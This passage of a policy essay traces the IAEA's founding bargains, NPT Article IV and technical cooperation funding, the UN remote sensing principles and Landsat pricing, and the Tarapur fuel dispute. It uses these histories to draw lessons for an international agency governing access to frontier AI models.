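India led the resistance to inspections. It wanted to leave them out of the Statute and settle them in the agency's agreement with each country. It also wanted to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS research reactor. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, argued that controls on natural uranium would favour countries with their own mines. He also objected to inspecting each new generation of material made from the original supply, because a country that had once accepted help would never be free of inspectors. One clause let the agency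 demand custody of plutonium that a country did not need for its reactors. Bhabha warned that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states that received help. Several developing countries compared the system to colonialism. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's book on the agency, says negotiators struggled to explain how inspections would work, which fed the suspicion that the great powers wanted to limit access.

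India secured wording that limited the agency's inspection rights to those relevant to the project, and France and Switzerland worked out a compromise on plutonium. The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of the other attempts to weaken inspections. They had reason to, since the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion in 1974 came from the CIRUS reactor.

India did better on Board seats. The eight-state draft had given the agency a Board of Governors with 16 members, ten of them chosen as leading suppliers of technology or uranium. India proposed reserving seats for the five most advanced nuclear states and for the most advanced state in each region not represented among those five. This gave India and Brazil seats they could expect to keep. Another ten members would be elected with attention to regional balance, for a total of 23. The Board still uses this formula, though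 it now has 35 members. The seats were valuable because the Board, unlike most UN executive bodies, controls the budget. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can only approve the Board's budget or return it with recommendations.

According to Fischer, the only major disagreements at the conference that adopted the Statute were over who should represent China and how inspections should work. The finance article received much less attention, yet it divided the agency's costs into two categories. Members pay for salaries, meetings and safeguards through compulsory shares of the regular budget, called assessed contributions. For materials and equipment it supplies to members, the agency can charge the recipient or draw on voluntary gifts. The Statute does not mention technical assistance by name. Fischer writes that Western governments also wanted to stop developing countries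 from using their votes to expand aid.

A late amendment made the split more important. Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed letting the agency inspect any nuclear activity of any state that asked. Cynical delegates doubted that any government would ask, and a committee working late at night did not bother to write a rule for recovering the cost. The clause later became a legal basis for inspecting nearly every country, and the regular budget paid for the inspections.

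### What Article IV obliges suppliers to do

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Article IV offers them technology. The draft that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 protected the right to civilian nuclear energy and to take part in exchanging information, but it did not require anyone to help. Mexico proposed requiring help from states able to give it, and other states without nuclear weapons supported the idea. After the General Assembly debated the draft in spring 1968, the two superpowers expanded the exchange to include equipment and materials and added a reference to the needs of developing areas.

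| Words in Article IV | What they require | What they leave to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy | nobody may read the treaty as a ban on civilian programmes that respect its ban on weapons | whether to sell sensitive technology such as uranium enrichment |
| parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" | suppliers must make some effort to let equipment, materials and information flow | which items, at what price, and how much is "possible" |
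| parties "in a position to do so shall also co-operate" | states that can help others develop civilian uses must do something | whether they can, and how much to give |

A supplier would clearly break the article by refusing all civilian trade with every treaty member, but probably not by refusing a particular reactor to a particular country. The treaty specifies no sum or deadline, and it provides no court or arbitrator to hear a disappointed state's complaint.

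The same treaty also limits what suppliers may provide. They may not help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and they must require inspections on what they export. After India's 1974 explosion the main exporters began to meet privately, first as the London Club and then as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and agreed to restrict exports of technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Developing countries called this a breach of Article IV. The exporters replied that an exchange that helps spread weapons does not count as "possible" under the treaty. The wording supports both readings, but in practice the exporters' reading prevailed because they controlled the supply. Some buyers accepted it outright, such as the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment to get American reactor technology.

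In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which has never joined the NPT, from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not put all their facilities under inspection. Treaty members had given up weapons partly in return for nuclear trade, and India got it while keeping its weapons. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner, and this mattered more than whether India had joined the treaty.

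### Paying for the help

The agency's help, which it calls technical cooperation, consists of training, equipment and visits by experts. By the end of 1996 its fellowships had helped train more than 19,000 people. A typical project in the early decades supplied one instrument or technique, a training course, a fellowship or two and a few months of an expert's time, often for farming, medicine or water supplies. Fischer notes that the programme had never been directly involved in building a nuclear power plant, and that since at least 1977 it had given no help with enrichment, reprocessing or similar technologies. It did help South Korea set up safety rules for its reactors. In a 2024 paper, the Vienna Group of Ten, made up of mostly Western governments, counted 146 agency members that had taken part, 35 of them among the least developed countries.

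Each year the agency sets a target for voluntary contributions to what is now the Technical Cooperation Fund, and members pledge and pay what they like. In 1959 the target was $1.5 million and members paid $875,000, or 58 per cent. In 1963 they paid 60 per cent of $2 million. The target then stayed at $2 million until 1970. In the 1970s donors became more generous, and in 1974 pledges exceeded the target.

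Donors may also pay in their own currency, which caused trouble when many currencies could not be converted. In 1978 the fund had about $10 million. It was $2.1 million short of the convertible currency that approved projects needed and had a $2.1 million surplus in currencies that few suppliers would take. The agency had to persuade experts to accept part of their pay in the currency of the country they were visiting.

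Developing states wanted to move the help into the regular budget, where payment is compulsory. Egypt, backed by India and others, proposed this in March 1980. The Soviet Union, the United States, Western Europe, Australia and Japan all resisted, so the recipients faced opposition from both Cold War blocs. A working group failed to reach agreement that year, as did another in the 1990s.

The G77 still asks for resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". This means that the fund should cover the sound requests, donors should pay what they pledge, and recipients should know the amount early enough to plan projects that take several years. The 2010 NPT review conference included the three words in its action plan. States undertook to make every effort to meet this standard, but the plan did not commit any government to a payment.

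The voluntary system has worked better than these complaints suggest. Fischer wrote in the 1990s that the agency had never cancelled or postponed an approved project for lack of money, because it estimated its income cautiously and checked it every month. In recent years payments have usually reached around nine-tenths of the target or more. But the agency cannot afford to approve every technically sound request. Since 1976 it has published those it cannot fund so that donors can choose among them, and the money given this way grew from about $400,000 in 1976 to $7.1 million in 1996. Donors can also use this method to favour NPT members, which the agency's own programme may not do. The American Peaceful Uses Initiative, launched in 2010 with a promise of $50 million over five years, likewise left the choice of projects largely to donors.

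### Tying help to inspections

Developing states had more success when they agreed to larger inspection budgets only in return for larger targets for the fund. The first three rows below come from Fischer and are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The last row is the cooperation target divided by the safeguards budget.

| | 1965 | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
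| Regular budget | 7.9 | 12.3 | 32.2 | 78.9 | 91.6 | 158.3 | 205.5 |
| of which safeguards | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 19.4 | 32.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Target for cooperation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 26.0 | 45.5 | 61.5 |
| Cooperation per $1 of safeguards | 5.65 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The NPT came into force in 1970, and the cost of inspections soon rose sharply. The cooperation target rose more slowly, and by 1980 it was down to 54 cents for each dollar spent on safeguards. In March of that year Egypt's representative told the Board that the agency could keep its members' confidence only if it balanced the two fairly. Over the next fifteen years the target grew almost sixfold, while the safeguards budget grew less than fourfold.

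The Western governments that controlled most of the money were also holding the regular budget to zero growth in real terms. The budget still more than doubled in dollars between 1985 and 1995, largely because the dollar lost about half its value against the Austrian currency in which the agency paid many of its bills. If Egypt had won in 1980, cooperation would have been part of the regular budget and subject to the same limit. Voluntary funding was less certain, but it probably grew faster than it would have in the regular budget. A government asking for a compulsory contribution should therefore also ask how it will grow.

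Linking the two budgets reduced everyone's security. Fischer writes that the search for balance, together with zero growth, unexpectedly capped the safeguards budget in real terms from 1980. During that decade Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. More money might not have exposed it, because Iraq hid much of the work at undeclared sites that inspectors did not normally visit. Even so, suppliers had reason to resent paying for consent to inspections that also protected the recipients.

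Donors paid more when they needed other countries' support. Fischer thinks they probably raised the target after 1970 to win support for the NPT and its inspections. For the same reason, they agreed in 1971 to a separate scale for the safeguards budget, which kept poorer countries' shares from rising much. The fund shrank in 1990 and 1992, when the Soviet Union and then its successor states could not pay much. It recovered from 1993, ahead of the 1995 conference where members would decide whether to extend the treaty.

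That conference made the treaty permanent, so developing states could no longer bargain over its renewal. The cooperation target was about $73 million in 2000. In 2003 the Board agreed on the first large real increase in the safeguards budget for many years, and as part of the deal the cooperation target would rise from about $75 million to $80 million by 2007. In the first half of the 2020s the regular budget was around €400 million a year, including roughly €150 million for safeguards, while the cooperation target was around €90 million. That is about 60 cents for each euro of safeguards spending, close to the low point of 1980.

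### Conditions and sanctions

The agency changed its conditions for technical assistance in 1979. Until then, recipients had promised not to use the assistance to further any military purpose. India had described its 1974 explosion as peaceful, so this wording left a gap. The agency's staff proposed a text that also banned nuclear explosive devices of any kind. Several states outside the NPT objected that the agency was imposing the treaty on countries that had refused to sign it. The Board adopted the new guiding principles by 22 votes to 3, with Argentina, Brazil and India against and four members abstaining.

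India announced that it no longer wanted the agency's technical assistance, and apart from some training courses it took no further part in the programme. Argentina also left, and returned in 1991. Brazil and Pakistan accepted the conditions one project at a time until they signed the general agreement, Brazil in 1991 and Pakistan in 1994. Fischer calls the quarrel one of principle, because it is hard to see how help with crops or hospitals could lead to a bomb. India had a large nuclear industry of its own, so it could refuse the help on principle with much less harm than a country that depended on the agency's radiotherapy equipment.

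Withholding help became a sanction in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2006 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) declined to support Iran's request for help with safety at its heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium, but approved Iran's other requests. In December the UN Security Council ordered the agency to limit its help to Iran mainly to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The agency reviewed the 55 projects involving Iran, and in March 2007 the Board agreed by consensus to stop 22 of them, entirely or in part. The Board's non-aligned members accepted this because the Security Council's binding order left them little choice.

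Syria's case went differently. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the United States later described as a nearly finished reactor. In 2008 Syria asked the agency to help it study sites for a nuclear power plant, a project worth about $350,000. The United States, Canada and Australia objected while inspectors were still investigating the bombed building. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, replied that the agency should not punish a country on an unproven suspicion, and the Board let the project go ahead. The objectors' worry proved justified in 2011, when the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor and the Board found that Syria had broken its obligations.

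The agency gave Syria a protection that Anthropic's foreign customers lacked in June 2026. One supplier government could not stop the project alone, because the decision belonged to a Board on which it had a single vote. The protection covered only the agency's part, a $350,000 study. Any reactor would have been subject to its supplier's own export rules, and promises of fuel would have needed separate arrangements.

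### The 2026 review conference

NPT members review the treaty every five years, and any agreed text needs consensus. Their four-week conference in New York in April and May 2026 ended without one, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on criticism of Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that the final draft had dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities that were under inspection.

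Article IV did not cause the breakdown. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft kept a section on peaceful uses and general language on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reviews the draft from the day before and finds friction over disarmament, Ukraine and Iran, but does not list access to technology as a source of friction. However, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still counts peaceful uses among the areas of division.

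Iran's complaint does bear on Article IV, though. A state accepts inspections partly so that others will treat its facilities as civilian, and bombing inspected facilities weakens that reason for accepting them. American officials would answer that the inspections had failed to settle what Iran was doing. The conference could not resolve this dispute, so its president never put the draft to a decision, and whatever it said on peaceful uses was not adopted. The 2010 promise to make every effort on cooperation funding therefore remains the last one that all members have agreed to. The next review conference is due in 2031. Governments that want guaranteed access to AI models should be wary of negotiating it in a forum where an unrelated dispute between two members can block the whole text.

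### An IAEA for AI

Many people have proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is one of the more detailed proposals. It describes an International AI Agency that would promote research, access and the sharing of benefits, develop safeguards, and check that states follow them. The agency could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, comparable to the NPT, only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield expects that setting this up may take decades. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power, which makes the biggest training runs expensive and hard to hide.

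The chip agreement would make refusal more effective than it was in the nuclear trade. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while only one to three companies handle many steps in making AI chips. A country refused centrifuge parts could look for another seller, as Pakistan did, but a country refused chips would have almost nowhere else to buy them. This gives states a strong reason to accept inspections. However, the agency's enforcement would work from the first day because it only requires suppliers to withhold chips, while someone would have to provide the promised help every year.

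A promise of "access and benefit-sharing" without a budget line would leave that to donors, and the nuclear record gives an idea of the result. It would probably be real and useful to many countries, mostly in the form of training and equipment for uncontroversial purposes. It would also be small. The IAEA's €90 million target is roughly $100 million. Divided among 146 countries, that comes to about $685,000 each, which at $30,000 to $50,000 a chip would buy

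$685,000 ÷ $50,000 ≈ 14 to $685,000 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 23 chips a year.

At the rate DeepSeek reported in 2025, those chips could serve roughly 130,000 to 210,000 people who each used 10,000 tokens a day, though electricity and staff would cost extra. The chips would not help a power-grid operator that needs a restricted cyber model, because the supplier won't sell access to it at any price. The agency's founders left the most sensitive nuclear goods to bilateral deals, and the suppliers of frontier models would have the same reasons to handle their most sensitive models that way.

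Middle powers would also have less to trade than non-nuclear states had in 1968. West Germany, Sweden and Italy could have built nuclear weapons within some years, so their promise not to was valuable, but few states could build a frontier model soon. The dangerous systems are in the supplier states, so an AI agency would have to inspect mainly American and Chinese companies, whereas the IAEA mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing would be giving up more than the buyers, and might well ask why they should also pay for benefits.

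The buyers' consent would matter most while the agency was being set up, because its founders would want many members for legitimacy and to make the chip rules work. The buyers could then ask for a clause that sets a minimum sum for access in the compulsory budget and raises it automatically whenever the inspection budget rises, so that they would not have to hold up inspections to get it. In 1956 India fought hardest over inspections and Board seats, but the finance article, which it had helped to draft, determined how much help the Board would have available to give. Under WHO's influenza framework, companies that use its virus network pay for preparedness in poorer countries. An AI agency could also raise money this way by charging developers for testing and certifying their models, if they needed certification to sell abroad.

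## Trading a veto for a right to data: satellite images

The states that bargained over nuclear technology wanted something its owners could withhold. When the United States began photographing the whole Earth from orbit, many of the same states objected instead that foreigners were collecting information about their land without asking, and demanded a veto. After more than a decade of talks at the UN, they gave up that demand and accepted a right to obtain the data.

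### Landsat and its ground stations

NASA launched the first civilian satellite for surveying land on 23 July 1972 and later named it Landsat 1. Its scanner recorded a strip 185 kilometres wide and could pick out features about 80 metres across, enough to show fields and rock formations but not vehicles. Anyone could buy the images. According to Williamson's *The Landsat Legacy* (1997), a digital scene cost $200, which covered copying and delivery.

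Selling to everyone also helped American intelligence. The United States had operated spy satellites since 1960 and wanted other governments to accept photography from orbit as lawful. *Earth Imagery's Colonial Legacy* (Van Eijk, 2023) quotes a US government committee that in 1966 saw "great potential political capital" in a civilian survey programme. In 1969 President Nixon promised the UN General Assembly that the programme would produce information for the whole world.

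The satellite could send images directly to the ground only while it was in view of an antenna. Elsewhere it relied on tape recorders, so NASA encouraged other countries to build their own receiving stations. Canada had one ready before the launch, and Brazil's followed in 1973. Each host paid an annual fee for the right to receive and distribute data, and set its own prices. Draeger, Holm and colleagues (1997), in *The Availability of Landsat Data*, count 17 countries that built stations over the first 25 years.

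A host country got more from a station than it would have from an account with the American data centre. It received images of its own territory and its neighbours' as the satellite passed, and it kept copies. None of the six tape recorders on the first three Landsats lasted as long as planned, so the foreign stations held images that the United States did not have. Rocchio and Campbell report in *Imaging the Past* that by September 2016 the American archive had taken in 3.9 million historic images from these stations, more than half of its total. The United States could still have stopped sending new data to a station, but it could not have taken back the images the station already had.

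### What the photographed states feared

UN documents call a country whose territory a satellite photographs the "sensed state". Stowe (1976), in *Diplomatic and Legal Aspects of Remote Sensing*, described these states' worries, although he was a State Department official defending the American position. They feared that rich countries and companies, which could interpret the images better, would know more than a sensed state's own government when negotiating over its oil or minerals. They also feared that neighbours could study their roads, airports and harvests. An Indian speaker quoted in Krafft's *In Search of a Legal Framework* (1981) expected companies that had located a country's resources to use loans to force it to grant development rights.

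The price of the images was only a small part of the cost of using them. Van Eijk cites NASA's 1972 estimates of $1 million for a suitable computer and $11,500 to process each scene. Oil companies could afford this, and after three years energy companies made up between a third and half of Landsat's customers. In its first year the satellite took enough images to cover Sudan ten times over. Chevron used Landsat data to prospect there and struck oil in the late 1970s, and van Eijk blames the rush that followed for decades of instability. Landsat was at most partly responsible, since Sudan's government had granted Chevron its concession and the country had already been through a long civil war.

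Poorer countries benefited from the images too. Krafft mentions that Thailand used them to manage its forests and Bangladesh used them to find new land forming in the Bay of Bengal. At a UN meeting in 1982, supporters of open distribution pointed out that nobody had claimed any damage. But a government that got a worse mining contract because the company knew more would have had trouble proving it, or even noticing.

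### Three drafts and a compromise

Argentina made the first proposal to the UN's outer space committee in 1970, according to Christol's *Mexican Contributions to the Development of Principles*. By 1975 the committee had three competing drafts, which Greenburg's *Third Party Access to Data Obtained via Remote Sensing* (1983) compares in detail. The last row of the table gives the text the General Assembly eventually adopted.

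| | Consent needed to photograph | Consent needed to pass data on | What the sensed state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1974 | yes | yes | full, unrestricted access |
| France and the Soviet Union, 1974 | no | yes | information on mutually acceptable terms |
| United States, 1975 | no | no | data no later than anyone else |
| UN Principles, 1986 | no | no | data on equal terms at a reasonable cost |

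Stowe objected to a veto mainly on practical grounds. An image strip 185 kilometres wide often crosses borders, and he thought that cutting the images along those borders would cost too much. One unwilling government could also deny its neighbours a picture of the whole region. He accepted that states control their minerals, but not that they control all information about those minerals. He also argued that a veto would make access less equal, since American taxpayers would be entitled to data they had paid for and some of it would inevitably leak to others. The United States was prepared to go ahead alone if the rest of the world insisted on restrictions.

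The demand for consent to be photographed faded during the 1970s. Nobody could enforce it, and its sponsors were also customers for satellite images. Brazil already had a working Landsat station when it proposed the treaty. The Soviet Union also opposed the demand, because it planned to expand its own satellite surveys. It privately urged Washington to accept limits on distributing images to head off limits on taking them.

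In 1979 the Soviet Union suggested requiring consent only for data that showed details smaller than 50 metres, which would have left Landsat's 80-metre images free to circulate. Supporters of open distribution replied that the actual detail of an image was hard to establish. In 1981 Colombia proposed letting anyone pass on general data about the Earth, but requiring a country's consent to pass on information about its crops or resources. Greenburg thinks this came closer to the real worry, exploitation. Supporters of open distribution answered that governments could use secrecy about harvests to manipulate markets.

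France's change of position helped settle the matter. France had co-written the 1974 draft that required consent to pass data on, but by the 1980s it was building SPOT, a satellite whose images it meant to sell worldwide. Having to get consent from every country it photographed would have hurt that business. According to Fukunaga's *Current Status and Recent Developments of Non-Discriminatory Principle* (2010), a French paper of 1985 became the basis for the final text, which left out distribution to third countries. SPOT went into orbit in February 1986, ten months before the General Assembly adopted the compromise.

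### What Principle XII promises

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Principles relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* without a recorded vote on 3 December 1986. The key provision, Principle XII, entitles the sensed state to data about its territory "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms".

This right covers three kinds of material. Primary data are the raw signals from the satellite, and processed data are the same signals in usable form. The sensed state can have both as soon as they are produced. Analysed information is what experts conclude from the data, such as a map of likely oil deposits. The sensed state has a right to this only if it is "available" and a state taking part in remote sensing possesses it. If Chevron's geologists drew the map, the Sudanese government had no claim to it under Principle XII, although this was the kind of knowledge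 that developing countries feared companies would have.

The developing countries gave up both vetoes for something the United States had already offered, since access for the sensed state was the one substantive point on which all three drafts of the 1970s had agreed. A lawyer quoted by Fukunaga concluded that the Third World had "lost on prior consent, but won on access", which overstates their gain. They did also get clauses requiring countries that operate satellites to consult a sensed state that asks for a chance to take part, and to promptly pass on data that could help a country facing a natural disaster.

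*Time for Improvement* (Kaiser 2016) explains that the Principles are a recommendation. They apply only to surveys of resources, land use and the environment, so they don't cover military images. Disputes go through existing procedures, which usually means diplomacy. Some lawyers argue that parts of the text have become customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they must.

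National licensing laws are easier to enforce. Canada's 2005 law on remote sensing requires satellite operators to offer a country's government raw data about its territory within a reasonable time and on reasonable terms. The United States put a similar duty on private operators in 1992. But the government that issues the licence enforces the duty and can make exceptions for security or foreign policy. India's 2001 policy offered everyone data coarser than about 5.8 metres on equal terms, but officials screened sharper images for sensitive sites.

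A sensed state can lose a source of detailed images of its own territory when it needs them most, as Ukraine did in March 2025. During the same dispute in which it stopped sharing intelligence, the US government suspended Ukrainian accounts on a portal that supplied commercial satellite images. Principle XII gave Ukraine no remedy because the images were for military use.

### Who decides what cost is reasonable

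In practice, the seller set the price. The Reagan administration wanted private companies to run Landsat, and Congress agreed in the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984*. A new company, EOSAT, took over the following year with a contract that let it set prices, according to OTA, the office that advised Congress on technology. The Act required EOSAT to offer unprocessed data to all buyers without discrimination, but EOSAT could meet that condition by charging everyone the same high price.

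The government had begun raising prices even before the transfer. In October 1981 the price of a standard digital scene went from $200 to $650, because the White House budget office wanted sales to cover operating costs. Draeger and colleagues give the average prices and sales of the American data centre, in dollars not adjusted for inflation:

| Year | Photographs sold | Average price | Digital tapes sold | Average price |
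|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 128,403 | $15 | 4,139 | $200 |
| 1983 | 76,621 | $30 | 5,599 | $500 |
| 1986 | 19,061 | $125 | 7,808 | $1,000 |
| 1989 | 3,623 | $150 | 9,103 | $1,000 |

Income rose from

128,403 × $15 + 4,139 × $200 ≈ $2.8 million in 1980

to

3,623 × $150 + 9,103 × $1,000 ≈ $9.6 million in 1989,

while the number of items sold fell by about nine-tenths. Some customers would have moved from photographs to tapes anyway as computers improved. But universities, local governments and poorer countries all bought less, and EOSAT's conditions of sale kept buyers from sharing what they had bought. In July 1988, nineteen months after the UN adopted Principle XII, the directors of Asia's national remote sensing centres met in Shanghai. Indonesia and Pakistan were among those that complained about the cost of satellite images. Nobody there could point to a figure that the UN text made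 unreasonable. At UNISPACE III (1999), a UN space conference, a proposal still called for a clearer definition of non-discriminatory access.

Foreign governments had more influence over the sale of weather satellites than over the sale of Landsat. When the Reagan administration proposed selling the weather satellites too, several governments warned that they would start charging for the weather data they had been giving the United States for free. Many American users also objected, and in November 1983 Congress prohibited the sale. *Effects on Users of Commercializing Landsat and the Weather Satellites*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, also records foreign worries about the sale of Landsat, but in that case the governments had no comparable supply of data to withhold.

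### What made the images cheap

Competition gave the sensed states other suppliers at first, and lower prices only later. SPOT could show details as small as 10 metres, compared with 30 for the newest Landsat, and EOSAT blamed subsidised foreign rivals for some of its lost sales. Even so, the directors in Shanghai complained about SPOT's prices as well as Landsat's. India launched its own survey satellite in 1988 and later sold images to others. Brazil, which had once demanded a veto, built satellites with China, launched the first in 1999 and from 2004 gave Brazilian users the images for free. Like the navigation systems that other states built, these satellites gave their owners a supply that Washington could not cut off, but most countries could not afford a satellite of their own.

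Decisions in Washington brought down Landsat's own prices. Sales never came near the $30 million to $40 million a year that officials had predicted, and in 1992 Congress reversed the commercial policy. It required that all users of the next Landsat pay the same price, no higher than the cost of fulfilling their request. Scenes from Landsat 7, launched in 1999, sold for about $600 each. Sending files over the internet then cut the cost of another copy to almost zero, and in 2008 the US Geological Survey announced that it would give away the whole archive.

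*Opening the archive* (2012) reports that the Survey's data centre supplied about 25,000 scenes in 2001, its record before the data became free, and about 2.5 million in 2010. Some of this hundredfold increase came from better computers, which let researchers analyse thousands of images at once. By 2020 users had downloaded 100 million scenes, and USGS's *Landsat Milestone One Hundred Million Downloads* estimates the benefit at $3.45 billion a year. But the United States can reverse its free-data policy. In 2018 the Interior Department considered charging again, though it did not do so.

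Principle XII had little to do with most of this. The United States had sold satellite images to every country for fourteen years before the Principles existed. Prices stayed high after the Principles were adopted and fell when an American law tied them to the cost of delivery. The right to data probably matters most in national licensing laws, which can require a private company to deal with a small or unpopular government it would rather ignore.

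### A reserved place in orbit

Countries on the equator made a more ambitious claim. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. This geostationary orbit is valuable for communications and broadcasting, but room is limited because satellites using the same frequencies must keep some distance apart to avoid interference. On 3 December 1976, seven equatorial states, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, declared in Bogotá that the segments of this orbit above them were natural resources under their sovereignty. At a 1977 conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, they insisted that any satellite placed in those segments needed their permission, according to Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

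The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming any part of space, and the satellite operators ignored the declaration. *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002) says the declaration "was not taken seriously". Colombia still referred to it at an ITU conference in 2015, and other delegations still refused to recognise it.

Developing countries had a more promising complaint about how the ITU shared out orbital positions. Whoever registered a satellite first generally got protection from interference, so the rich countries that launched early could fill the best positions. The ITU had already planned positions for broadcasting satellites in 1977. Its members extended this planning to part of the spectrum used for ordinary satellite communications at sessions in 1985 and 1988, which Oberst (2000) calls "extraordinarily contentious". Under the plan, published in the ITU's *Final Acts of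 the World Administrative Radio Conference* (1989), every member state received at least one position with reserved frequencies, whether or not it had a satellite to put there.

The equatorial states' claim would have let a handful of countries charge everyone else for permission, while the plan gave every country a modest share. Satellite operators also needed the ITU, where each member had one vote, because without common rules their signals would interfere with one another. The drawback for operators was that the reserved frequencies could sit idle for years. A reserved share also didn't provide a country with a satellite, and the race continued outside the planned bands, where countries and companies registered "paper satellites", systems they might never build, to hold places in the queue. In 2002 Colombia was again asking for equitable access.

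### Israel's limit on detail

One state, Israel, did get control over images of its territory, through the US Congress. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 allows the US government to license American companies to collect or distribute images of Israel only if these are no more detailed than what "is available from commercial sources". Brothers (2020), in a briefing for the US licensing office, dates the resulting limit of 2 metres to 1998. An analyst told Michigan Public (2023) that no comparable rule protects American territory.

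Through its allies in Washington, Israel got what Argentina and Brazil could not get from the UN in twelve years of negotiation. The rule was much easier to enforce than a treaty because most commercial images came from American companies, which needed a licence to operate. Regulators also applied the limit to the Palestinian territories, whose people had no say, and it hampered archaeologists and human rights researchers working there.

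The protection depended on foreign competitors not selling sharper images. European and Korean companies had been selling them for years when Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, announced that a campaign he had led with a fellow archaeologist to reform the restrictions had succeeded. The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) concluded that foreign companies readily and consistently sold images of Israel at 0.4 metres, and it lowered the limit from 2 metres to 0.4. Payload, a space industry publication, reports that in August 2023 the government lifted all its limits on detail except the one for Israel.

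### Which terms would work for AI

Landsat data eventually became free under a rule of equal treatment at the cost of delivery, because one more copy costs almost nothing. Each answer from a frontier model uses computing power, so the same formula would never make AI free, and a buyer would also need a promise of capacity. A formula is still better than the word "reasonable", because if the contract ties the price to the supplier's cost per token, the price falls whenever that cost does. Suppliers would object that American taxpayers paid for the Landsat satellites, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have to earn back what they spend on training. The parties could add an agreed share of that spending to the price, or cap the price at what comparable American customers pay.

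Non-discrimination is harder to carry over to AI because of the harm a model can do. Suppliers could sell 80-metre images to everyone because they were of little use for an attack, and they screened the sharper ones. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is broadly similar. An AI version of Principle XII would therefore probably guarantee access to the model that foreign customers can already buy. It would protect those customers from being singled out. But the June 2026 order covered every foreign national, so the principle would have helped then only if it also required suppliers to treat foreigners as well as they treat Americans.

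The idea that a state should receive information about itself fits AI well. When a company uses a restricted model to search for flaws in the software that runs a country's hospitals or power grid, it learns something about that country that its government may not know. The government could ask to hear about serious flaws no later than any other government does. This would take no chips and would not spread the model's abilities. Intelligence agencies that hoard such flaws would resist the idea. Security researchers would also object to telling many governments before a patch exists, since any of them might leak the flaw or exploit it. The proposal partly meets the researchers' objection, because a company that had told no government would not have to tell any.

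Buyers could also use the American rule on images of Israel to their advantage by asking that a restriction on a model end once a model of similar ability is available elsewhere. The release of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model, would have triggered such a clause for Mythos Preview. After that release, keeping Mythos Preview from a friendly government would have done little to stop attackers. The clause would be less useful to a government willing to run the Chinese model, but many governments would rather not use a Chinese model to defend a power grid.

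Someone would have to decide when two models are similar. For satellite images of Israel, the Commerce Department made the equivalent decision, and it left the resolution limit at 2 metres for 22 years. An AI agreement could instead have a testing body that both sides trust, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, compare the models every three months.

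## Making access hard to cut off

Even a well-worded right to supply does little for the buyer if the supplier stops delivering. The standard example is Tarapur, a nuclear power station north of Mumbai. In August 1963 the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the station would need for about thirty years. In 1980 an American regulator refused to license the next shipments.

### Tarapur

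According to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, India chose American reactors in 1963 over French ones that came without inspections, because the US Export-Import Bank offered a favourable loan. The agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement* (1971), left India almost completely dependent on the United States for fuel. India could run the station only on American uranium and on plutonium made from it. It could hold no more American fuel than one full loading plus whatever both governments thought necessary for steady operation, so it could not stockpile enough for a long interruption.

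India made the plutonium for its May 1974 nuclear explosion in its CIRUS reactor, which used American heavy water. As far as Washington knew, India had kept its promises about the Tarapur nuclear plant. But the United States had warned India four years earlier not to use American material in any explosive, as Senator John Glenn recalled at hearings of the U.S. Senate (1980). Congress responded to the explosion with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which gave foreign buyers two years to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. After that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses such exports, had to refuse exports to buyers that had not accepted. India declined, saying it would accept these inspections only when all other countries did, including those with nuclear weapons.

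On 16 May 1980 the commission unanimously turned down two shipments totalling 38 tons. President Carter overruled it a month later. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, but Congress could stop them only if both chambers agreed, and the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46.

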